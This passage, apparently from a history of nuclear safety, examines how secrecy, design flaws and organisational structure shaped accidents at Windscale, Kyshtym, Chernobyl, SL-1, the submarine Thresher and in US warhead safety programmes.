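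On 8 November, the day of that exchange, the government published a White Paper with what Macmillan called a "less technical version" of the report. Arnold objected most to the White Paper's criticism of some of the staff. Her own book on the fire lists a range of deficiencies at the plant and calls the fire "an accident waiting to happen". She told Barnaby that a well-known man had pressed her to leave out the passage about unfairness to the workers. The Public Record Office opened the government's papers on the fire in January 1988, under the rule that released most official files after thirty years, though officials still withheld a few (Hansard, 1988). A scientific journal printed Penney's full report in 2017.

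Most of the technical lessons of the Windscale fire seem to have become public despite the secrecy. According to Hansard, Cecil Parkinson, the energy secretary, told the Commons in 1988 that the released papers held no new information on the fire's causes or effects, and that the government had published four White Papers within a year of it. Some evidence supports him. The fire had released polonium, which Windscale made for bomb triggers, and two papers by the Authority's own staff mentioned the polonium in 1958, one of them in *Nature*. Macmillan also appointed the industrialist Sir Alexander Fleck to recommend changes, and the Authority strengthened its safety organisation.

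When a member of Parliament asked Macmillan for an independent committee of scientists, he answered that nearly all the real experts worked for the Authority. In 1959 Parliament created a licensing system for reactors but exempted the Authority from it. Lord Hatch, a Labour peer, said in 1989 that an earlier leak in 1957, which affected milk from more than 800 farms, had been concealed from the public.

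### The waste tank at Mayak

The 1957 Kyshtym explosion happened at Mayak, a plutonium plant beside a closed city that Soviet maps left out, and is named after the nearest town they showed. Mayak stored liquid waste in buried steel tanks, which needed cooling because radioactive decay kept heating the waste. The cooling of one tank failed and the liquid dried out. On 29 September the remaining salts, mostly nitrates and acetates, exploded with the force of at least 70 tonnes of TNT. About nine-tenths of the radioactive material fell close by. The rest, some 2 million curies, drifted north-east and contaminated a strip about 300 kilometres long.

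The authorities moved more than 10,000 people away over the next two years, in many cases without telling them why. A regional newspaper said the strange glow in the sky was the northern lights. The state still opened a research station in the contaminated area in 1958, and Soviet biologists later published many papers on how strontium and caesium moved through lakes, soil and animals. The papers left out the place and cause of the contamination, so a reader might have taken it for a deliberate experiment.

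The exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned the disaster in *New Scientist* in November 1976, almost in passing, because he assumed Western experts knew about it. Sir John Hill, who chaired the UK Atomic Energy Authority, called the story rubbish. Medvedev then went back to the Soviet papers, which described contaminated lakes far too large for an experiment and species of plants and animals that pointed to the Urals. By 1980 scientists at Oak Ridge had reviewed the same literature and agreed that there had been a major accident. The Soviet government admitted it in 1989.

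In 1977 the Central Intelligence Agency released files under the Freedom of Information Act that contained reports of a nuclear accident in the region, some from around 1960. The reports were vague and disagreed on the cause. Critics of nuclear power suspected that the agency had kept quiet to spare the American industry embarrassment, but it may simply have been protecting its sources, as intelligence agencies routinely do.

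The engineering lesson from the tank explosion at Mayak did not spread. American weapons plants also kept hot, nitrate-rich waste in tanks, and around 1990 engineers at Hanford, in Washington State, were still trying to find out whether some of these tanks could explode. Secrecy about Mayak did little harm to research on contaminated lakes, but it did more harm to research that might prevent another explosion, because that depended on knowing what had gone wrong in the tank.

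### How an RBMK could speed up when it should have stopped

The RBMK, the Soviet power reactor that failed at Chernobyl, had a graphite core like the Windscale piles but used water as its coolant. In most Western power reactors the water also slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction weakens if the water boils away. In an RBMK the graphite slowed the neutrons, and the water's main effect on them was to absorb some. Where water turned to steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons while the graphite kept slowing the rest, so the reaction sped up, produced more heat and boiled more water. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and say that a reactor with this feedback has a positive void coefficient.

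The best technical account of this is *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), in which advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their 1986 findings. It reprints the report of a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg, which gives measurements from Chernobyl's first reactor. The void coefficient was −0.16β with fresh fuel and 215 extra absorbers in the core, and +4.9β once the fuel had aged and the staff had removed all but 39 of the absorbers.

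The symbol β stands for the small share of neutrons, well under 1%, that emerge seconds late. These late neutrons make a chain reaction slow enough to control. If something boosts the reaction by more than β, it can grow without them, and power can multiply within a fraction of a second. A coefficient near +5β means roughly that turning all the water to steam would boost the reaction by five times β. The designers had calculated that losing the water would add about 2β at first and then shut the reactor down by itself.

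The control rods also had a fault. Each had an upper section that absorbed neutrons and, below it, a length of graphite called a displacer. When the operators raised a rod, the displacer took the place of some of the water in the channel. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so this made the rod more effective when it came back down. But the displacer was shorter than the seven-metre-high core. With the rod fully raised, the displacer sat in the middle, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.

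When an operator pressed the emergency button, the rod began to descend at about 0.4 metres a second. For the first three seconds, the absorbing section was only just entering the top of the channel, while the graphite pushed water out of the bottom and sped up the reaction in that part of the core. If enough rods were already partly inserted, their absorbing sections outweighed this effect. Shteynberg's commission cites a later study that found the button cut the reaction strongly with the equivalent of 30 rods in the core, but increased it for the first eight seconds with the equivalent of only seven.

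On 26 April 1986 the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could keep the cooling pumps running. The power had fallen much too low, and they had withdrawn nearly all the control rods to bring it back to 200 megawatts. In Nuclear Engineering International's timeline, the operator pressed the emergency shutdown button at 01:23:40. Three seconds later the power had passed 530 megawatts and was still climbing. Experts still disagree over whether the rods or the steam started the surge. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer, objected to the account in INSAG-7, a report by the IAEA's advisers, arguing that the slowing pumps had not raised the power. The advisers thought the order of events mattered little, since the defect in the rods and the one involving steam could each have destroyed the reactor.

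### The warnings before Chernobyl

Engineers had seen both defects. On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel broke in the first reactor at the Leningrad power station, and radioactive material escaped. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. But in May 1976 the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the Soviet weapons programme and was responsible for the RBMK's design, set up a commission whose members asked for a faster emergency shutdown to counter the void effect. Shteynberg's commission took the request as a sign that the members knew the design was to blame. Nobody built the faster system or told the people in charge of RBMK plants the real cause. The IAEA's advisers found that the operators at Chernobyl did not know what had happened at Leningrad.

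Engineers discovered the fault in the rods late in 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. It was also found during the start-up of Chernobyl's fourth reactor, more than two years before that reactor exploded. This time the chief design engineer informed every RBMK plant. He promised to limit the number of rods that operators could withdraw completely, but never did. Apparently many people believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, and the matter was forgotten.

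The operators had a rule to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, and they broke it on the night of the accident. But their instructions did not explain that the emergency button depended on this rule. They thought its purpose was to keep the power evenly spread. The instrument that calculated this number of rods was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

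INSAG-7 attributes this to "lack of communication" between plants and designers, and to a poor safety culture, a term the advisers had coined after the accident. It does not blame military secrecy. Deliberate concealment is easier to show after the accident than before it. At an IAEA meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet experts put most of the blame on the operators. They conceded the void effect, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, but did not mention the rods. Reports to the government's commission had described design defects by early June. The Soviet side publicly acknowledged the rod effect in 1987. Even in 1990, when Shteynberg proposed a new inquiry, the official who approved it warned him that it could have serious political consequences.

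### Design, production targets or secrecy

The Chernobyl reactor was dangerous because it was badly designed, but the design does not explain why it stayed dangerous once people knew. Shteynberg's commission listed many breaches of Soviet safety rules that were in force when the reactor was designed. The commission worked for the nuclear regulator, which had its own reasons to accuse the designers, but the changes made after the accident support its case. Within six weeks the authorities announced extra absorbers, a minimum of 30 rods instead of 15, and a stop to prevent operators from raising rods all the way. Engineers could have made these changes in 1984.

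Production targets explain more of that. Planners chose the RBMK for Chernobyl because the equipment was easier to get, although their own study rated it worst of three options on engineering and cost. Removing absorbers got more energy out of each load of fuel. The designers rejected a rapid emergency shutdown for most situations, arguing that the stations supplied too much of the grid's power to switch off suddenly.

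The argument against secrecy as a main cause is that the Ignalina warning reached the plants and made no difference. Warnings can also be lost when no secrecy law is involved. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water. Operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake eighteen months later. Before the second accident, an engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged it to warn its customers, but it did not.

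Still, the Leningrad case fits secrecy better than carelessness, because somebody supplied a false cause. Control by a weapons ministry also mattered there. Until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, so the people who knew about the defects and the people who could have ordered repairs answered to the same minister. A different ministry ran Chernobyl. In the United States, critics had forced the AEC's experts to testify under oath about emergency cooling, but nobody outside the Soviet ministry could do anything similar.

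The weapons programme was not the only cause of this secrecy. Soviet officials hid ordinary failures as well as military ones, including many airliner crashes, and they lied about the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk. A purely civilian ministry might well have concealed the Leningrad accident too. By contrast, Britain's Windscale was a weapons plant and its secrets concerned an actual military agreement, yet the public had a reasonable summary within a month and the newspapers could attack it. Arnold told Barnaby that British secrecy had also outgrown its purpose. She said that fear of spies made it safer to keep everything secret, and that the habit became a culture that was difficult to change.

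## US Navy reactors and submarines: a military safety record

The United States Navy, which has run reactors at sea since 1955, is the best evidence that a security agency can look after safety. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), which is in charge of the reactors, reports that by December 2024 its ships had steamed more than 177 million miles on nuclear power. It was operating 97 reactors and had more than 7,600 reactor-years of experience, with no reactor accident. In *Access anywhere, anytime*, its director, Admiral William Houston (2026), reported more than 179 million miles by April 2026.

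The method the AEC used to estimate a ceiling of one catastrophe in 500 reactor-years also applies to the Navy's record. If each reactor had a one in 2,500 chance of an accident per year, the Navy would have had only about a 5% chance of completing 7,600 reactor-years without one, so the true risk is probably lower. The record is good, but it doesn't prove that naval reactors are safer than civilian ones. If the Reactor Safety Study was right to expect one damaged core in 17,000 reactor-years, commercial plants would have about a 64% chance of running for 7,600 reactor-years without an accident. Commercial plants did have an accident at Three Mile Island, but one accident is too few to settle the comparison.

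### One office from design to disposal

In 1946 Hyman Rickover, a Navy captain, went to Oak Ridge to learn how reactors work. In August 1948 the Navy put him in charge of a new nuclear power branch. The next year he arranged for the AEC and the Navy to run their submarine reactor work jointly, and he held a post in each. He led the joint program until 1982. The arrangement continued after the AEC was abolished, and the director now holds posts in the Navy and the Department of Energy. Admiral Frank Bowman told the Senate that as director he had direct access to the secretaries of both departments (*Statement of Admiral Frank L. Bowman*, 2000).

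By law, this one office, usually called Naval Reactors, is responsible for research, design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance and disposal. Its two laboratories, Bettis in Pennsylvania and Knolls in New York, work only on naval reactors. Headquarters engineers make every major technical decision, and their representatives watch the work at shipyards and contractors. Used fuel goes to Idaho, where scientists compare each core's behavior with its designers' predictions.

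The director also chooses the officers. Houston (2026) says in *Statement of Admiral William Houston* that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, as Rickover did. Those selected spend 24 weeks in class and another 24 learning to run a working reactor under supervision. Rickover wanted operators to understand the reasons for each procedure as well as its steps, because a submarine carries no scientists to consult.

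He was also cautious about design. The Navy tried a reactor cooled by pressurized water in *Nautilus* and one cooled by liquid metal in *Seawolf*, then used water in every later ship. The AEC was still moving safety money to sodium-cooled breeders more than a decade later. Naval reactors are small, and they settle after a disturbance without immediate action by the crew. Their fuel has to hold its radioactive material through the shock of an explosion. Much of this is required for combat as well as for safety, since a reactor that fails in battle is useless to the Navy.

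The cost of the safety work is hard to determine because the same office pays for safety and performance together. Houston's budget statement for 2027 has headings for the new missile submarine, for handling used fuel and for buildings, but none for safety.

### The loss of *Thresher*

USS *Thresher* was the first of a class of attack submarines that could dive to 1,300 feet, while other postwar American boats could reach about 700 feet. On 10 April 1963, after nine months of repairs at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in New England, she sank during a deep-dive test off Cape Cod. All 129 men aboard died.

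A Navy court of inquiry could not establish the cause for certain. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), later given to Congress, describes the sequence the court considered most likely. A pipe joint burst and flooded the engine room. Spray short-circuited the electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to surface by blowing compressed air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air froze and blocked the pipes.

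*Thresher* had about 3,000 joints brazed with silver alloy, a cheaper method than welding. During the repairs, the shipyard tested 145 of the older joints with a new ultrasonic technique and found that 14% were substandard. If the rest were similar, more than 400 joints were substandard. The shipyard stopped testing because it had a deadline.

Reactor plants had far better workmanship than the rest of the submarine. According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, investigators found two levels of standards in every nuclear submarine. The written requirements were fairly similar, but workers outside the reactor plant treated theirs as goals. After a small pipe failed aboard *Thresher* in 1961, Rickover had ordered welded joints in all nuclear systems exposed to seawater and in any pipe that crossed the reactor compartment, even pipes that were not his responsibility. Nobody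 ordered this for the rest of the boat. Rickover estimated that building the whole submarine to standard would have added about 2% to its cost.

The Navy built the reactor plant and the rest of the submarine in the same shipyard, under the same secrecy and the same pressure to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, so military control can't be what made the reactor plant better. Rickover's office enforced its specifications, while the rest of the Navy often did not. The Navy had a warning in 1960, when a failed joint nearly sank the diesel submarine *Barbel*, but the court found that it had not shared what it learned.

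Rickover's reactor program also made mistakes. Retired captain James Bryant and a team of volunteers described one in articles for the U.S. Naval Institute, an independent association of naval professionals, drawing on the inquiry's testimony. In 1961 Rickover had agreed that *Thresher* should run her reactor's coolant pumps at fast speed during deep dives, so she could accelerate to the surface. The pumps could have run on the battery at slow speed, but at fast speed they depended on electricity from steam-driven generators. When that electricity failed, the pumps stopped and the reactor shut down.

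The shutdown procedure then kept the reactor safe but cut off steam to the engines. A reactor that has just shut down still holds a few minutes' worth of useful heat, and Rickover testified that it was enough to drive the submarine to the surface. He had approved a way to use this heat on one missile submarine, but not on *Thresher*.

Safety research also came too late. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, engineers finished a computer study of how to recover from an emergency at 1,300 feet some months after *Thresher* sank, a year after she had entered the shipyard. It showed that her ballast system could not blow air fast enough. Bryant's team doubts that there was a major flood. They think slow leaks made the boat too heavy, and they point out that the court reported a year before searchers photographed the wreck.

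### How SUBSAFE certifies a submarine

The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, in June 1963, less than two months after the sinking. SUBSAFE aims only to keep water out of a submarine and to make sure the boat can recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

When a shipyard installs a pipe that carries seawater through a submarine's hull, it needs records that trace the metal to its origin, which can mean the quarry. This is according to *USS Thresher* (2023), an account by NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships. The welder signs a form for each joint, an inspector files the results of the weld test, and someone else records that the pipe held under pressure. The Navy calls these papers "objective quality evidence" and keeps them for the submarine's whole life. A pipe without them does not pass, even if the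 weld is good. If a mechanic opens the pipe ten years later, new papers must name whoever authorised, did and checked the work. The court that investigated the loss of the *Thresher* had struggled to find out which joints the yard had tested because the records were so poor.

Auditors check a sample of each submarine's papers and equipment before it goes to sea. They also audit the organisations that do the work, including contractors and the Navy's own headquarters. Three separate offices must agree before a submarine sails. One sets the technical rules, another manages the building programme and its costs, and the third runs the audits. In 1962, by contrast, Navy procedure let the shipyard commander decide how far to pursue bad joints while he was trying to meet a deadline.

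Sullivan told Congress that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years, and that it had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified one. NAVSEA (2024) repeated the claim about certified boats. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 20 more by 2026, but that figure overstates what SUBSAFE achieved, because the old rate covers the primitive boats of 1915 and two world wars, and submarines would probably have become safer without it.

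USS *Scorpion* sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had not certified her under SUBSAFE, so her loss does not count against the programme's record. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented, but NAVSEA wrote in 2023 that she sank for "unknown reasons". If the cause is unknown, certification might have prevented the loss. The Navy was also still sending an uncertified submarine to sea five years after the programme began.

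In the mid-1980s, reviewers of SUBSAFE found that past success had made people complacent and that they were beginning to treat standards as goals rather than requirements, as shipyard workers had before *Thresher* sank. The Navy had set up an independent audit office in 1985, and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 made the review more urgent. In 2003, the inquiry into the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* named SUBSAFE as a model for NASA.

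### The Army's reactor in Idaho

The Army also had a reactor programme, but its results were very different from those of Rickover's Navy programme. Yet both were in the same division of the AEC, and the Army programme's chief held posts in both the Army and the AEC, just as Rickover did in the Navy and the AEC, according to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*.

The Army wanted small reactors to power radar stations in the Arctic, and it tested a prototype called SL-1 in Idaho. A contractor, Combustion Engineering, ran it with military crews. On the night of 3 January 1961, three men were reconnecting the control rods to their motors, which required lifting a rod about three inches by hand. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor* (2024), the reactor released so much heat in four milliseconds that the water around the fuel flashed to steam. The steam drove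 the water above it into the lid, and the vessel rose nine feet. All three men died.

Investigators calculated in the Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961) that the central rod must have moved more than about 20 inches, nearly as fast as a person could pull it. They thought the least implausible explanation was that the rod had stuck and then come free while somebody was pulling hard, though they had no direct evidence. Other rods had been sticking for some time, and strips of boron, which absorbs neutrons, had bent inside the core. The reactor kept running even though the contractor and the AEC's operating staff knew about such faults.

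The investigators suggested that an independent technical audit might have led to more caution. The chain of command was complicated, and the soldiers had learned to run a shift but didn't know enough reactor physics to judge the danger. The investigators wrote that responsibility "cannot be limited to any one person". Rickover used to say that if you can't point to the person responsible when something goes wrong, no one was ever responsible.

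The SL-1 accident helped safety research, at least for a while. Operators at other Idaho reactors rewrote their procedures, and some reactors stayed shut for two years. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pressed for more work on sudden power surges, which brought strong support for a programme of experiments on them. The Army's interest in reactors faded for other reasons, and in 1965, with the Vietnam War straining its budget, it dropped the mobile reactor it was developing.

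The Army is now returning to reactors under a May 2025 presidential order. The National Academies' *Powering the U.S. Army of the Future* (2021) had suggested that the Army copy Naval Reactors. According to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the Army's 2025 draft regulation borrows from the Navy's practices, among others.

### Who checks the Navy

Most of the evidence for the Navy's reactor record comes from the Navy. The Environmental Protection Agency and the states take samples around ports, and in 2022 Johns Hopkins University extended a health study to more than 370,000 shipyard workers. The Navy reports that the study found no cancer risk linked to radiation. Outside checks like these could reveal a large leak but not a near miss aboard a submerged submarine. The DNFSB (2003), the federal board that advises on safety at defence nuclear sites, based its praise of Naval Reactors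 on reports the programme had sent it. Even the official history began because Rickover urged the AEC's historians to write it.

The secrecy can be hard to challenge. According to Bryant's complaint in *Bryant v. Department of the Navy* (2019), a Navy officer told him that his article on how the Navy came to build deep-diving submarines contained secret propulsion data, but would not say where. At that point the Navy had published only 19 of about 1,700 pages of testimony from the *Thresher* inquiry.

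In 1998, the Navy began reviewing the inquiry's records for release. *Fifty-Seven Years Later*, by Bryant's lawyer (Eatinger, 2020), reports that the Navy had declassified up to three-quarters of them by 2012 and then decided not to publish. Bryant sued in July 2019. In February 2020 a judge ordered the Navy to review 300 pages a month, and the first records came out that September. The AEC handled the SL-1 accident very differently. Congress printed the investigators' report within about five months, and the public could buy it for 55 cents.

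The delay probably did little harm to the Navy's own crews, because the Navy had sent the court's report to its fleet commanders in the 1960s and redesigned the ballast systems. But the delay kept outsiders from judging Rickover's part in the disaster. When most of the testimony was still secret, *Invention & Technology* portrayed him mainly as the man who had kept his own area in order. The decision about the pumps makes that picture less flattering. The delay may also have hurt the Navy's training, since Bryant told USNI News' *Panel* (2021) that submarine safety instructors could now use the documents in the classroom.

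### Crews who live beside the reactor

A simple explanation for the Navy's care is that its people share the danger, while the managers of a power company can live far from their plant. A submarine's crew sleeps close to the reactor and relies on it for air and water. Designers and senior managers regularly go along on sea trials, and Rickover rode *Thresher* on her first trial.

Submarine crews lived just as close to the danger of flooding, but the Navy did not guard against it with the same care. Seventeen civilians died on *Thresher*, most of them from the shipyard that had repaired her. The SL-1 crew were working on top of their reactor. Soviet submariners also lived beside their reactors, and a loss of coolant aboard *K-19* in July 1961 killed eight of them within weeks.

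Sharing the danger gives people a reason to be careful, but they also need the power to act on it. Rickover could insist on welded pipes, but the *Thresher* officers who raised concerns could not insist on changes. Her first captain, Dean Axene, wrote in November 1962 that her most dangerous condition was flooding near her maximum depth. The Navy moved him to another submarine before the repairs were finished, although he had asked to stay. Just before the last voyage, the crew took 20 minutes to isolate a simulated leak in the engine room. The chief engineer asked for more drills, but his superiors refused.

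The Navy also had to satisfy the ports its nuclear ships visit, which number more than 150 in over 50 countries and dependencies. A serious accident could have closed many of them to the ships. Naval Reactors says it recognised from the start that foreign and American ports would accept the ships only if they were safe.

Rickover's method may not work in other organisations. In September 2003 a Naval Reactors official warned a safety board that the Navy programme's lessons "may not transfer" to organisations with different missions, cultures or leaders, according to a transcript held by the Department of Energy. Milton Shaw had already applied the Navy's standards to the civilian programme, where they helped to delay the main cooling experiment by years. Rickover was building one kind of reactor for one customer and decided what was good enough, while Shaw had to find out whether other companies'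 designs would work.

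## Nuclear warheads: safety research inside classified laboratories

American missile submarines carry nuclear warheads as well as reactors, and different people are responsible for the warheads' safety. Two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, design the nuclear parts. A third, Sandia, designs most of the rest, including the electrical system that arms and fires the weapon. The AEC funded all three, and the Department of Energy now does. But the armed services hold the finished weapons, so a laboratory that finds a fault in one cannot fix it on its own.

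The worst accident these engineers try to prevent is an unintended nuclear explosion. A more likely accident is a crash that sets off the chemical explosive inside a warhead and scatters plutonium, which can cause cancer if inhaled. A panel of physicists estimated in the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) that such a blast could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, compared with about one square kilometre for a fire without a blast. The same engineers have usually also worked on security, which includes preventing anyone from using a weapon without authority.

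### Three bomber crashes

In the 1960s the Air Force's Strategic Air Command kept some B-52 bombers in the air with nuclear weapons, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 24 January 1961 one broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two four-megaton bombs fell out. According to Sandia's reports on the accident, published by the National Security Archive (2022), one bomb's parachute opened and the bomb went through its normal arming sequence on the way down, but a switch was still set to "safe". A later Sandia evaluation concluded that only this switch "stood between the United States and a major catastrophe".

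In January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling plane over southern Spain. Three of its bombs landed around the village of Palomares and the fourth fell into the sea. The chemical explosives in two of the bombs that hit land went off and spread plutonium over the village. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near the American air base at Thule, Greenland. The explosives in all four of its bombs went off, and crews spent four months removing contaminated ice and snow.

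Strategic Air Command cut back these flights after Palomares and ended them after Thule. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, says the official reason for the first cut was that the flights cost too much and mattered less once missiles could hit the most urgent targets. Stevens, an engineer who led Sandia's first nuclear safety department, sounds unconvinced. After the flights ended, no American weapon scattered plutonium in an accident through 1990. Ending the flights probably did more for safety in those years than any device the laboratories invented.

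### One in a million and one in a billion

The chemical explosive in a warhead has to go off in a closely coordinated way to cause a nuclear explosion, but an accident may set it off at a single point. Engineers call a warhead one-point safe if the chance that such a detonation produces a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT is at most one in a million. Designers have to achieve this in the nuclear design itself, without relying on a separate safety device.

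An electrical fault could also fire the weapon in the normal way. Before 1968, a typical specification limited the chance of this to one in a million but left unclear whether that meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee between the Pentagon and the AEC, worried about how this would look if somebody calculated the risk for the whole stockpile. If the limit applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 of them, the chance of at least one accidental explosion would be 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000, or about 1%. Stevens writes that no one in authority could have accepted this, and that Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million per accident.

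Walske's letter of March 1968 set two limits on the chance of a premature nuclear detonation. In normal conditions, meaning the storage, transport and handling that a weapon is expected to survive in working order, the chance must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a crash, it must not exceed one in a million per warhead per accident. For 10,000 warheads, the first limit gives a total risk of about one in 100,000, which Stevens thought was probably acceptable.

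The multiplication is useful because it turns a limit on one weapon into a risk for the whole country. But Walske's reassuring figure covers only normal conditions, and the frightening cases were all accidents. If 1,000 warheads went through serious accidents, the second limit would allow about a one in 1,000 chance that one of them exploded. That is 100 times the figure for normal conditions, and the way to reduce it is to have fewer accidents. The calculation also assumes that every warhead meets the standard, which many older ones did not, and that failures are independent, although one design flaw would be present in every copy of a weapon.

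Nobody can check the limits by experience either. To be 95% confident that an accident has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion, engineers would need to see about three million accidents without one, by the same arithmetic that gave the AEC its one-in-500 ceiling for reactors.

### Safer electrical systems and explosives

Sandia had spent far more effort on making weapons work than on making them safe in accidents. In the mid-1960s Tom Brumleve, a Sandia engineer, wrote a memorandum titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", which pointed out how few staff assessed safety compared with reliability. Sandia recalled the memorandum and kept one copy on file. Donald Cotter, a manager, told Brumleve to argue from specific cases instead of generalities. Stevens thought the memorandum ignored what Sandia had achieved and could have damaged the lab's influence.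 But in February 1968, weeks after the Thule crash, a vice president called a review of nuclear safety and invited Brumleve. Sandia set up its new safety department afterwards.

The department's engineers burned and crushed weapon parts and found that fire could turn an insulating circuit board into a conductor, so a circuit designed to be safe might not be safe in a burning aircraft. By 1972 Sandia had a better approach, in which two independent barriers keep electricity away from the parts that fire the weapon. Each barrier opens only for a signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. Other essential parts fail early in a fire, disabling the weapon before the barriers fail. According to the House Armed Services Committee's panel, each barrier should fail in fewer than one accident in 1,000. If the two are independent, the chance of both failing is below one in a million, which is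 how Sandia meant to meet Walske's limit for accidents.

The laboratories also developed explosives that are much harder to set off by shock or fire. These make it far less likely that a crash will scatter plutonium, but they contain only about two-thirds as much energy per pound. A warhead that uses them has to be heavier or less powerful, so the services had a military reason to resist them, whereas the electrical system was relatively simple and cheap.

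### Coded locks

Permissive action links are locks that keep a weapon from working until somebody enters a code released by a higher authority. They grew out of worries around 1960 that an ally or a rogue officer might try to use American weapons stationed with NATO allies. Many officers disliked them because a lock might also stop a weapon from working in war. Stevens describes how Marv Gustavson, a Livermore scientist who kept arguing for better locks, was an official observer in 1968 on a study of how well nuclear materials and weapons were protected. Officials refused him the clearance he needed to visit NATO sites and openly said that his advocacy was the reason. The clearance system let the people he might criticise keep him out.

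A lock on another country's nuclear weapon also protects Americans, so there is a case for sharing the technology even with rivals. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Jeffrey Ding, 2024) compares American decisions about sharing it with the Soviet Union and Russia, China and Pakistan. In 1962 a Pentagon official described the locks in public, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them, but did not reveal the engineering. China showed interest in the locks in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration declined to share them. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its weapons but did not supply locks for them. Officials feared that the hardware would reveal too much about American weapons, and much of the relevant information was Restricted Data.

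Ding argues that a government can share a simple technology by describing it, but that sharing a complicated one requires experts to work side by side, which takes trust as well as permission. Secrecy therefore blocked a safety gain in these cases, but distrust was also an obstacle. A Pakistani officer, for example, might reasonably suspect that an American lock had a hidden off switch. One argument against sharing is that a government with good locks may feel free to keep more weapons assembled and ready to fire.

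### Sixteen years of warnings

Robert Peurifoy joined Sandia in 1952 and became its leading advocate for weapon safety. PBS's *The Accident Report* describes how shocked he and Stevens were to learn how vulnerable the weapons were to accidents. Peurifoy took charge of weapon development in 1973, insisted on the new electrical system in every new design, and wanted to refit the weapons already in service. When he briefed Sandia's managers in February 1974, opponents replied that a refit would imply that Sandia had been wrong for years, that newer weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that research money should not go to bombs already in the stockpile.

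One vice president, Glenn Fowler, took his side. In November 1974 Fowler signed a letter to the AEC saying that seven types of weapon carried by aircraft needed to be refitted or retired. According to the National Security Archive, the AEC and the Pentagon responded with "mostly delaying actions". Sandia's staff took burned and crushed weapon parts to briefings to illustrate their concerns. Cotter, who by then held Walske's old job at the Pentagon, was furious because he saw the briefings as an attack on how he managed the stockpile.

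The laboratories and the services sent technical specialists to a serious study in 1975 and 1976, and Stevens praises their work highly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a separate study of the stockpile at the same time. It left out nuclear explosions caused by accidents because the first study covered them. The Joint Chiefs did not give Sandia the results of their study, although a Sandia employee had worked on it full time.

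In September 1980 a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. The same week a missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, killing one airman and throwing out its nine-megaton warhead. The government still did not start modifying older weapons until 1984. By 1990 the Sandia engineers had briefed about 5,000 people.

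### The Drell panel and the W88

Pressure from outside the weapons programme led to action. Senator John Glenn visited Sandia in 1989, heard Peurifoy's briefing and raised the matter with the Secretary of Energy. In the spring of 1990 the *Washington Post* reported the danger. That June Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed the weapon that worried Sandia most, a short-range missile carried by B-52s, from bombers kept ready on the runway.

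Congress asked three physicists to investigate. Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) largely agreed with Sandia, both in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* and in their longer report to the House Armed Services Committee. Only 52% of the stockpile had the modern electrical system, 18 years after Sandia developed it, and only 25% had the safer explosives. They found no technical reason for further delay. They blamed a stockpile programme that gave new weapons priority over refits, and a policy that asked for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements". They wanted independent teams to challenge every weapon's design, because most officers on the existing review groups reported to the service that would use the weapon.

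The panel's hardest case was a new warhead, the W88, made for the Navy's Trident II submarine missile. In 1983 the government had chosen the conventional explosive for it over a safer one, and the warheads sat close to a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate. The panel worried that an accident while sailors were loading a missile might set off the motor and then the warheads, scattering plutonium or possibly causing a nuclear yield. Using the safer explosive would have meant giving up about 10% of the missile's maximum range, one of its eight warheads, or some explosive power. Supporters of the 1983 decision had argued that the extra safety was almost worthless because submarine bases were so isolated.

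The panel said that nobody had the data to show how well the W88 met the standards, and it asked for a review before production went further. It did not say that the warhead was unsafe. The Navy kept the W88. The refitted warheads that the Department of Energy began delivering in 2021 had new conventional high explosive in place of the ageing explosive. The Navy held the reactors in the same submarines to a stricter rule, perhaps because a warhead that might scatter plutonium can still work as intended in war.

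### Good engineering or good luck

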